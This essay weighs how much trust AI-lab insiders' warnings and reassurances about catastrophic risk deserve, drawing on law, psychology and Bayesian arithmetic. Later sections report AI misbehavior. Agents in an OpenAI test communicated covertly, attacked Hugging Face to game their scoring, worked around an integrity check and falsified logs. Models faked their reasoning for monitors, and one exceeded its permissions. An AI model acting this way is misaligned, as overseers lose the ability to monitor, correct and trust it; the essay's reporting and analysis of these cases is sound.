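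Specialists can say more about smaller disasters. Talking Points Memo, which endorsed Marcus's point, suggested imagining a rogue AI that seizes the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone else out. Engineers who run grids could estimate how likely that is and how long it would take to restore power.

Journalists decide which of these people the public hears. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained in Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the article, people in the industry get a respectful hearing whether they promise great benefits or predict catastrophe, while critics are ignored or put in the "sceptics box". When Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College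 London, worries that rules built around a fantasy of the future would distract from governing existing technology.

Bender's complaint doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, since journalists could call the wrong people for bad reasons and still get a fair estimate. But if most of the people quoted in a week's coverage work in the industry, a reader who counts them learns more about whom reporters call than about the danger. The complaint also points to a problem with deference, because someone who lets lab staff tell her how large the risk is may also be letting them decide which risks to talk about.

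### Rules for courts and rules for belief

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and worries about extinction herself. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless expresses some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. She compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumors about where the defendant was, although a rumor is evidence and a perfectly rational reasoner would use it. Science has strict rules too, because everyone has biases and peer review is easier to enforce than virtue. These rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of global warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

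These rules don't apply to private beliefs. A juror can vote to acquit because the evidence was insufficient and still decide not to hire the defendant as a babysitter. An outsider can agree that a regulation shouldn't rely on Hubinger's 10% and still raise her own estimate after reading it, even if she couldn't defend her likelihood ratio to a skeptic.

Arrhenius is a slightly unfair example, because we remember him for being right. There must have been plenty of speculation in 1896 that nobody now mentions. He also published a calculation that other scientists could redo, and Hubinger's post did not include one. So his case shows that a speculative claim can be true, but not that his contemporaries should have taken his word for it.

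On policy, Cotra mostly sides with the rules. She thinks loosening them would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than well-designed AI regulation. But she fears that AI changes faster than anyone can study it. In a randomized trial by METR, early-2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study late-2025 tools, the design broke down because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed what they worked on. Cotra still hopes researchers can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

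Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anybody who must use some estimate should prefer the one from trained forecasters, because specialists tend to forecast worse. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI might develop, disagrees. In an online discussion he gave four main reasons to defer to people:

- They have a visibly good record in exactly the domain in question.
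- They come from a field that selects hard for being right about it, as mathematics does.
- They keep making arguments that hold up.
- They are honest and much smarter than you.

He thinks that superforecasters, people with outstanding records mainly on geopolitical questions, fail these tests on AI, partly because they have underestimated its progress.

But lab staff do little better on the same tests when the subject is extinction. They have no record of predicting it and no credential for doing so, which also counts against them on Goldman's tests. Their arguments convince some outsiders but not Marcus. Many of them are very clever, but Larsen points out that many of the cleverest people a few hundred years ago were superstitious. His criteria are a good reason not to defer to superforecasters, and they apply equally to Hubinger.

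An outsider can give insiders' forecasts no special weight and still be quite worried. These arguments don't entitle her to keep her own estimate of 1%, which is also a guess, and experts' guesses vary widely. In a December 2024 survey that the commentator Hanania reproduced, the middle half of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment ranged from 1% to 25%.

### When the size of the discount matters

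Some decisions come out the same however much weight insiders get. A precaution is worth taking if

risk × share of the risk it removes × size of the loss > cost

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution would halve the risk but impose a loss of 5, the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, since 1% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. Somebody who accepts Hubinger's 10% should want it, and so should somebody who cuts that figure to 2% because they think lab staff exaggerate fivefold. If the precaution imposed a loss of 25 instead, the threshold would rise to 5%, and only the first person should want it.

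One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true of any precaution worth taking even when the risk is below 2%, but not of one worth taking only when the risk is at least 5%. Discounting insiders' forecasts matters most for expensive measures, such as a halt to AI development. These are also the measures for which Narayanan and Kapoor most want reasons that the public can examine.

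They distrust this style of calculation. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can justify drastic measures, and if someone counts extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any measure. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe. They would rather have governments adopt policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, because governments don't need insiders' forecasts to decide on those.

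A forecast of the risk also leaves out how much of it a precaution would remove. If the precaution that costs 5 removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, its threshold is also 5%. Lab researchers have no special insight into how much of the risk a treaty or a licensing rule would remove.

Low estimates can mislead for a related reason. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. People would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed, so a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of extinction quite low, even though the asteroid would still need to be deflected. Similarly, a forecaster may say 2% because she expects governments to restrict AI. To compare her 2% with Hubinger's 10%, a reader needs to know what each of them assumes governments will do.

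## The case for trusting warnings more than reassurances

Some people give insiders extra weight and others give their forecasts none, but both groups treat worried and calm insiders alike. Others think the weight should depend on whether the insider is worried or calm.

People who work at frontier labs usually gain when their company does well. They may own shares, and they probably want to be promoted and to stay on good terms with their colleagues. Saying publicly that AI is under control puts none of this at risk, but warning that it might kill everyone could bring regulation, frighten customers and annoy their managers. Insiders who warn the public anyway probably have a reason, most obviously that they believe what they are saying. Those who reassure the public may be sincere too, but they might well have said the same thing even if they weren't.

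We reason like this about waiters. If a waiter recommends the lobster, you learn very little, but if he quietly tells you to avoid it, you order something else. His warning is a statement against interest, a claim that works against the speaker's own interests, so he is less likely to make it if it is false.

### Damaging admissions in court

American courts have long used this idea. They normally exclude hearsay, which is something said outside court that a lawyer offers as proof. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for certain statements that damage the speaker's finances or expose her to a lawsuit or prosecution. The damage must be so great that a reasonable person would have made the statement only if she believed it. The committee behind the rule assumed that people don't say such things "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true", a phrase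 the New Jersey Courts quoted in a report on their own rules.

Lawyers can use the federal hearsay exception for statements against interest only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, so it is a substitute for questioning her. In criminal cases they may also need supporting circumstances, and a December 2024 amendment requires judges assessing that support to consider any evidence that backs up or undermines the statement. Reporters and officials can often question a lab researcher, so they should ask for her reasons and documents before they try to judge how much her statement harmed her.

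The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows how narrow the principle is. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car for weaving and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to a man called Williamson and that he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent began arranging a trap there, Harris admitted he had made that part up but still said he was carrying the drugs for Williamson. He then refused to testify, and the trial judge let the agent repeat the whole story to the jury.

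The Supreme Court decided that the exception covers only the particular remarks that damaged Harris. He gave up his only possible defense by saying he knew about the cocaine, but he may have helped himself by naming Williamson, since minor figures in a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than the people in charge. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Four of the nine justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the cocaine and he lost very little by confessing.

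An outsider can judge the claims in Hubinger's post separately in the same way. His 10% was about AI in general, so it reflected on Anthropic's rivals as much as on Anthropic, and people who think fear sells can argue that it helped the company. It is harder to see how Anthropic gained from his saying, weeks before its stock market listing, that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The admission therefore deserves extra trust more than the forecast does. Similarly, if an executive says that AI could kill everyone and that only careful companies like his should build it, the first claim may be against his interests, but that is no reason to believe the second. And a lab that admits to an accident after a journalist has discovered it has given up about as much as Harris did.

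Courtroom admissions also differ from forecasts because the speaker usually knows whether what he admits is true. The Supreme Court listed several things that can go wrong with hearsay, including that the speaker is lying, misperceived what happened, or remembers it badly. The fact that a statement harms the speaker's interests is mainly a protection against lying. That is often enough with a confession, because a man who robbed a bank knows that he did, but it isn't enough with a forecast like Hubinger's, where the doubt is about what he knows. If a researcher said instead that her team had dropped the hardest questions from a safety test, she would be acting against her own interests to report something she was in a position to know.

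### How listeners react to a surprising speaker

People seem to apply the principle without legal training. In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment about a small town in the American West where the main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the problem so that participants started out neutral, then had them read part of a campaign speech by a mayoral candidate who took the environmental side.

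*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how the researchers made a lawyer's speech expected or surprising. They varied whether he had been associated with industry or with environmental groups, and whether his audience consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected of him.

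Participants who heard what they expected from the lawyer with an environmental past thought he was sincere but saw the facts in a biased way. Those who heard him tell environmentalists what they wanted to hear thought he was insincere. Critics made the same two charges, bias and lying, against lab staff in September. A listener applying the against-interest principle properly has to ask about both, because a researcher can go against her employer's interest while saying exactly what her audience hopes to hear.

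Wood cites nine earlier papers with broadly similar results, though she notes that some studies failed to find the effect. Her own follow-up, in which a student gave his views on restricting pornography on campus, is inconclusive. She writes in her results section that participants moved further towards the speaker when his position was the expected one, but in her discussion section she writes the opposite. She also found that people who heard an unexpected position remembered fewer of the arguments for it, and suspected that they stopped listening closely once they had decided the speaker was unbiased. An earlier experiment on subjects that students cared about more, including their job prospects, had found the opposite. But if Wood is right about subjects people care less about, a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests could persuade them partly by discouraging them from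 checking it.

None of this proves that the listeners were right, since the river's condition didn't depend on who gave the speech. We need to go back to likelihood ratios to find out when a warning deserves more trust than a reassurance.

### Working out the asymmetry

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. She asks an insider, who either warns her or reassures her. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often lab staff would warn people with and without a real danger.

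Assume first that the insider's interests favor reassurance. He warns her 40% of the time if the danger is real, because speaking up is costly and many people won't do it, and only 5% of the time if it isn't. Then

after a warning: 1/4 × 0.40/0.05 = 2, or a 67% chance of danger

after a reassurance: 1/4 × 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.16, or a 14% chance of danger

The warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 8, while the reassurance multiplies them by 0.63, because six in ten insiders would have offered reassurance even if the danger were real. The case for trusting warnings more rests entirely on this difference, and it is strong on these assumptions.

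The case for trusting warnings more depends on warnings being rare. An outsider who starts with a 20% belief in the danger should expect a warning only 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05). She has a small chance of a large rise in her belief and a large chance of a small drop, and these balance out because her average belief after asking has to equal the 20% she started with. She can roughly check her assumptions against the share of a lab's staff who issue warnings. If it were well over 40%, she would have to conclude that they warn more readily than she had assumed.

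In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) models how a rational decision maker should use advice like this when it is imperfect and sometimes takes resources to obtain. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

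Using the numbers above, suppose an official will restrict AI only if she thinks the chance of danger is above 50%. A neutral adviser who is right three times in four, whether or not the danger is real, has a likelihood ratio of 3. His warning would raise her estimate from 20% to 43% and his reassurance would lower it, so neither would change her decision. A warning from the adviser who leans towards reassurance would raise her estimate to 67%, so he is the one worth consulting. Calvert concludes that under some reasonable conditions a rational person should practice selective exposure, though it usually sounds like a vice. An official who thinks AI is probably safe could have good reason to spend her time with optimists, provided she pays attention if one of them becomes worried.

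### What if alarm sells?

Many people in September assumed the opposite, that insiders benefit from raising alarm because fear sells. Which way money and position push lab staff is an empirical question, but suppose an insider who profits from alarm warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. His warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to 27%. His reassurance has a ratio of 0.10/0.40, or one-quarter, and lowers her estimate to about 6%. In this case the reassurance deserves more attention than the warning, for the same reason as with the mechanic on commission.

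The outsider probably doesn't know which kind of insider she is hearing from. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she should average their chances of making each statement. A warning then comes 65% of the time if the danger is real and 32.5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 2. A reassurance comes 35% of the time if the danger is real and 67.5% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 0.52.

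| What the outsider assumes | Ratio for a warning | 20% rises to | Ratio for a reassurance | 20% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest favors reassurance | 8 | 67% | 0.63 | 14% |
| Alarm sells | 1.5 | 27% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Either, with equal probability | 2 | 33% | 0.52 | 11.5% |

In the last row a warning doubles the odds and a reassurance roughly halves them. The asymmetry has almost vanished.

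The combined ratio for a warning is 2, not the 4.75 she would get by averaging 8 and 1.5, because a warning is also evidence about the speaker. On these numbers, insiders who profit from alarm issue warnings 66% of the time, and the others only 12% of the time. So when she hears a warning, she should think it about 85% likely that the speaker profits from alarm. The people who heard Hubinger's post and immediately suspected marketing may have been reasoning in roughly this way, which is not irrational.

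But they should still have become more worried. An outsider who starts at 20% and is 85% sure that a warning is the kind that sells ends up at 33%. If she were certain of it, she would still end up at 27%. Ignoring the warning altogether would be justified only if the likelihood ratio were 1, and the fact that an insider has something to sell doesn't establish that.

A little doubt about whether interest favors reassurance greatly weakens the argument for trusting warnings more. If the outsider is 90% confident that it does, the ratio for a warning falls from 8 to about 4.3, and her belief rises to 52% instead of 67%. The remaining 10% matters so much because people who profit from alarm give so many false warnings. On these numbers, they account for more than half of the warnings she would hear in a safe world.

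Sincere mistakes also weaken the argument, even if nobody profits from alarm. The 5% rate of false warnings assumes that almost nobody would warn the public against their own interest unless the danger were real. But some people who work on alignment would be worried whether or not it was. If 20% of insiders would give a warning when there was no real danger, the ratio drops from 8 to 2, even though each of them is still speaking against their own interest. The prospect of personal loss doesn't deter people who are sincerely wrong, including any who have resigned or given up money.

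### Honest people who shade what they say

The arithmetic so far holds the insider's chances of warning or reassuring fixed. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) shows that a listener's suspicions can change what even an unbiased adviser says, when all she wants is to be useful. Its opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to deal with racism. If she says this to a policymaker, he will think it more likely that she is racist and take her less seriously on everything else. To avoid this, she may recommend a policy that she thinks is wrong.

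In Morris's model, an adviser has imperfect evidence about which of two equally likely situations is real. She may want what the listener wants, or she may be biased and push him in one direction whatever the evidence shows. For AI labs, the two situations are that the danger is real or that it isn't, and a biased adviser always wants to reassure. Suppose the evidence is right 75% of the time and half of all advisers are biased.

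The against-interest principle holds, as its supporters say, if the adviser will speak only once. She then has no reputation to protect, so unbiased advisers report their evidence and biased ones reassure whatever their evidence. Only an unbiased adviser would warn, so a warning raises the listener's belief in the danger from 50% to 75%. A reassurance could come from either kind of adviser, so it lowers that belief only to about 42%.

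It starts to fail when the adviser expects to speak again. After each piece of advice the listener finds out whether the danger was real and revises his opinion of her. If biased advisers always reassure, and she gave him a reassurance that proved correct, the chance that she is unbiased is now

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that his adviser is unbiased. She honestly reassures him, and events prove her right. He now trusts her less than before, because biased advisers reassure people even more often than unbiased ones do. If her reassurance had proved wrong, he would put the chance that she was unbiased at 20%. A warning would have convinced him that she was unbiased, whether or not any danger appeared.

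So an unbiased adviser whose evidence is reassuring has a reason to give a warning instead. She loses something by misleading the listener now, but he will listen to her later, when the decision may matter more. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough to her, the first piece of advice conveys no information. The listener knows that unbiased advisers have a reason to warn him whatever they have seen, so he has no reason to believe their warnings.

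Trusting warnings more than reassurances would work less well once lab staff knew that outsiders were doing it. The more firmly outsiders believe that calm staff are protecting the value of their shares, the harder it is for an honest employee to be calm in public. Some will say nothing, and others will sound more worried than they are.

The same thing can happen inside a company. At a lab where people admire worry, a researcher who thinks the risk is 2% may fear that her colleagues will attribute her calm to greed, so she says "maybe 5 or 10%" to keep her influence over the next safety decision. The pressure runs the other way at a lab where people admire calm. A researcher there who thinks the risk is 20% may lower her figure, with equally good intentions, because she fears being taken for a fanatic. Both researchers may have the same salary and number of shares, so an outsider who looked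 only at their money would miss these pressures.

Lab staff who speak in public may face both suspicions at once, since some listeners think they are exaggerating the danger and others think they are hiding it. Morris says that when listeners suspect bias in both directions, advisers who can choose among more than two messages will cluster in the middle. For example, someone who privately puts the risk at 1% would say 5%, and someone who puts it at 60% would say 20%. This may partly explain why Hinton's and Hubinger's public estimates are so close, although they may also simply hold similar views.

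Taking an unpopular position doesn't prove honesty either. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, extend Morris's model to three rounds of advice and add a third type of expert, who always tells the truth. Biased experts now have a reason to imitate the truth-tellers. Under some conditions, an unbiased expert can set herself apart from the biased ones by taking the unpopular position even when she knows it is false. At a lab where everyone worries about catastrophic risk, a researcher who calls it overblown may strike outsiders as refreshingly blunt. She may be right, but she may also be saying it to improve her reputation.

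In Morris's model, suspicion also restrains biased advisers, who sometimes tell an inconvenient truth to build trust, and it helps listeners find out who is biased, so he doesn't conclude that listeners should stop being suspicious. The harm comes when honest advisers care so much about looking unbiased that they stop reporting what they know. An adviser who simply hates lying would distort her advice less than the honest adviser in his model.

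His result also applies only to what he calls soft information, such as an expert's overall impression, which she can't prove. If an adviser can show afterwards what she saw, concern for her reputation can keep her truthful. A p(doom) is extremely soft information. A log of what a model did during a test is much easier to verify, so a researcher who expects outsiders to see the log can't easily make the test sound more alarming or more reassuring than it was.

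### Speaker, claim and audience

The fact that lab staff gain when their companies do well therefore isn't enough reason to trust their warnings more than their reassurances. Outsiders need to know whether the particular speaker stands to gain or lose by making that claim to that audience.

People who have worked at the same company can have different incentives to warn about AI risk. An engineer who is waiting to sell his shares may lose money if his warning leads to regulation. The head of a safety team may get a bigger team if her warning is heeded. A former employee may have no shares left and a new career that depends on people taking the danger seriously. An outsider can learn almost nothing about which of these warnings went against the speaker's own interests just from knowing that all three people have worked at Anthropic.

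The content of a warning matters because some warnings are also advertisements. If a lab employee says that a new model is frighteningly good at finding security holes, banks may want to buy it. Huang had this in mind when he told investors that talk of cybersecurity dangers created demand. If the employee says that the same model ignores instructions, fewer banks will want it. Reassurances vary in the same way. Saying that a model is safe to use helps to sell it, but saying that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous might not.

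The lawyer in the river experiment gained credibility by praising environmental rules to company workers, and a lab researcher who warns a room full of investors deserves some of the same credit. She deserves less if she gives the same warning at a conference of people who work on AI safety. A post on X reaches investors, colleagues, regulators and friends at once, so it can hurt her standing with one group and improve it with another.

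Sometimes an outsider can answer all three questions. If the head of a product team tells investors that the product failed a safety test, a ratio well above 2 seems reasonable. But when an outsider can't tell whether an insider's interests favor warning or reassuring, she has no good reason to treat a warning as much stronger evidence than a reassurance.

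## What insiders can see that outsiders cannot

Even an insider with nothing to gain either way would deserve extra weight only if she knew something outsiders don't. Lab staff can see unreleased models, training runs, internal incidents, unpublished safety tests, and company plans. Most of this is evidence about how models behave today, and much weaker evidence about whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2036.

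### The private evidence

Insiders' most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The public had already seen one sign of this when an Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But outsiders can't find out how such a model behaves over a week of ordinary work until the company releases it, if it ever does.

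A training run is better evidence about the future, because a lab can see its progress speeding up before anyone else does. In November OpenAI published some of its internal measurements of log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematics problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47%. Few outsiders would have guessed from those numbers alone that a model could now do original mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, based on experience that outsiders don't have. He concedes that the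 score doesn't translate directly into what a model can do.

Outsiders hear about incidents mostly when a lab chooses to report them, as Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* pointed out. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is even half right, outsiders have been reasoning from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Incidents show how today's agents behave under pressure and how well a company monitors them, but they don't show how a superintelligence would behave.

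Labs publish many safety tests, but these don't always cover what their staff are using. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported Chan's view that the published tests may not reflect how the labs use their models, which often run internally with safeguards switched off. So a lab's staff may know that an accurate test result describes a safer setup than the one they currently use.

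Insiders' knowledge of their company's plans is more relevant to long-run risk. As the head of a safety team, Hubinger was in a position to know when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. An outsider could not have known this. But a company can change its plans, and rivals and governments can disrupt them.

We can estimate roughly how much all this could change a forecast. The invented breakdown of Hubinger's 10% started from a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within the decade. If a training run made him certain that somebody will, his 10% would become 20%. To go much higher, he would have to become more confident that a superintelligence would turn on people. Tests on current models are only indirect evidence of that, and for the rest he depends on published arguments.

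### Models that staff don't want released

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

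Neither company denied this in the statements Mills quoted. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

All of this is strong evidence that the disputes are real, but weaker evidence of what the models do, since the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results. "Many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand. One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An outsider could have said the same, because it is an argument about future models. The report of false reasoning deserves more weight as testimony, because somebody must have seen it happen.

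In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the reason was that the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorized to do. A company that cancels a launch presumably loses money, so the decision is better evidence than an anonymous complaint. Outsiders still don't know how often the model exceeded its permissions, or by how much.

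Insiders may not know either. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in September that models notice so much about their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes Selsam's prediction that models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not. Hubinger also said in September that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard". If they are right, private test results are becoming less informative even to the people who have them.

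### What OpenAI missed in July

Insiders have no advantage on things that nobody at their company has noticed. In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Gioino noted that the company's monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. If an OpenAI researcher had said on 15 July that the company's agents were under control, she could have been sincere, but anyone who gave her words extra weight because she worked there would have been misled.

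On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report and outside researchers published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior comes from the longer report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

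OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, and they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. They also believed the program would check whether they had reached their answers honestly, and hundreds worked on ways around that check, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set it up.

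Even logs are not fully reliable. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records the team examined, agents had falsified some of the actions shown. The falsifications it found were small tests, but the team could not rule out more elaborate ones it had missed.

The investigators had trouble even though they had access. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back with more data. They substantially revised their account both times. The records were so long that the team handed much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", in a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,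 METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident. These investigators could not run the main one, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The team did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most to a forecast. OpenAI has given some public evidence on whether there was a wider pattern, saying in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

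Insiders don't all see the same things. One observer outside the labs writes that teams are becoming more siloed, and fears that leaders could withhold information from staff to head off a revolt, though the observer knows of no egregious case. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an account from Mikita Balesni, who did safety research at OpenAI until recently. In his last week there, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already promised them much more. When Balesni asked his colleagues why, "Nobody had a good answer". This evidence is thin, but it suggests that outsiders should ask which models and records an insider has worked with, because someone who studies one model's reasoning may know no more than the public about another team's training run.

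### What silence tells an outsider

Because labs decide what to publish, outsiders also have to interpret what the labs leave out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered a seller who can withhold information but can't get away with lying, because buyers can verify his claims. They showed that a buyer who assumes the worst about anything the seller omits can learn everything.

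Suppose labs run a safety test with scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest and each score is equally likely. If no lab published, outsiders would assume the average, 3. Labs that scored 4 or 5 would then publish to look better. The remaining labs would average 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave only scores of 1 and 2, so labs with a 2 would also publish, and outsiders could infer that any lab still silent had scored 1. If a company could easily prove good news and doesn't, outsiders should infer that the news is worse.

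But publishing can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Suppose the harm to a lab from publishing slightly outweighs the benefit of a one-point rise in outsiders' estimate of its score. Labs with a 4 or a 5 still publish, but a lab with a 3 would rather let outsiders assume a 2. Outsiders can then infer only that a silent lab has a score from 1 to 3, which is bad news but not the worst. Pachocki admitted that publishing the log-perplexity figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", so OpenAI's earlier silence about them didn't show that it was hiding something alarming.

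A lab's silence is also weaker evidence when the lab may not have the information. OpenAI, for example, said nothing about its agents between 13 and 20 July because it hadn't yet worked out what they had done. Suppose that 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass a test, and that a lab publishes passes and hides failures. An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and is sure the lab tested it, should raise her estimate to 50% if she hears nothing, because silence is four times as likely with a dangerous model (80%) as with a safe one (20%). If there is only an even chance that the lab ran the test, she would hear nothing 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 60% of the time with a safe one. Silence is then only 1.5 times as likely with a dangerous model, and her estimate should rise only to 27%.

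The argument fails altogether if nobody can verify that a model is safe. If Selsam is right that models behave well when they suspect a test, then a clean result from a safe model looks the same as one from a model that is pretending. A lab with a safe model therefore gains little by publishing such a result, and outsiders shouldn't be very reassured if it does or hold it against the lab if it doesn't.

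Milgrom and Roberts also assume that the listener knows what the speaker wants her to believe, which isn't always clear with AI. News that a lab has become much faster at building models would please investors but alarm people who worry about losing control of AI, so an outsider can't easily tell how to interpret the lab's silence about speed. The argument works even less well for individual employees, who may keep quiet to keep their jobs or, after leaving, because an agreement bars them from criticizing the company.

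An outsider doesn't have to be good at this if other informed people have interests opposed to the company's. Milgrom and Roberts found that, under some conditions, these people will disclose whatever the company leaves out. The employees who talked to Mills did something similar, but the theory requires information the listener can check, and anonymous staff rarely provide it.

### Inspectors inside the labs

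Another way to learn what a company doesn't disclose is to place outside evaluators inside it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. In September Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said that evaluators must keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the terms of their access.

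Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October, broadly comparable to the access Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom.

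OpenAI announced its program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are more restrictive and vary by organization.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | METR, except for narrow redactions such as customer data; METR can say whether it thinks they were justified |
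| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions about biological risk | Anthropic, which must give permission |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment tests, over six weeks | Transluce, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

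METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior in a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. thezvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

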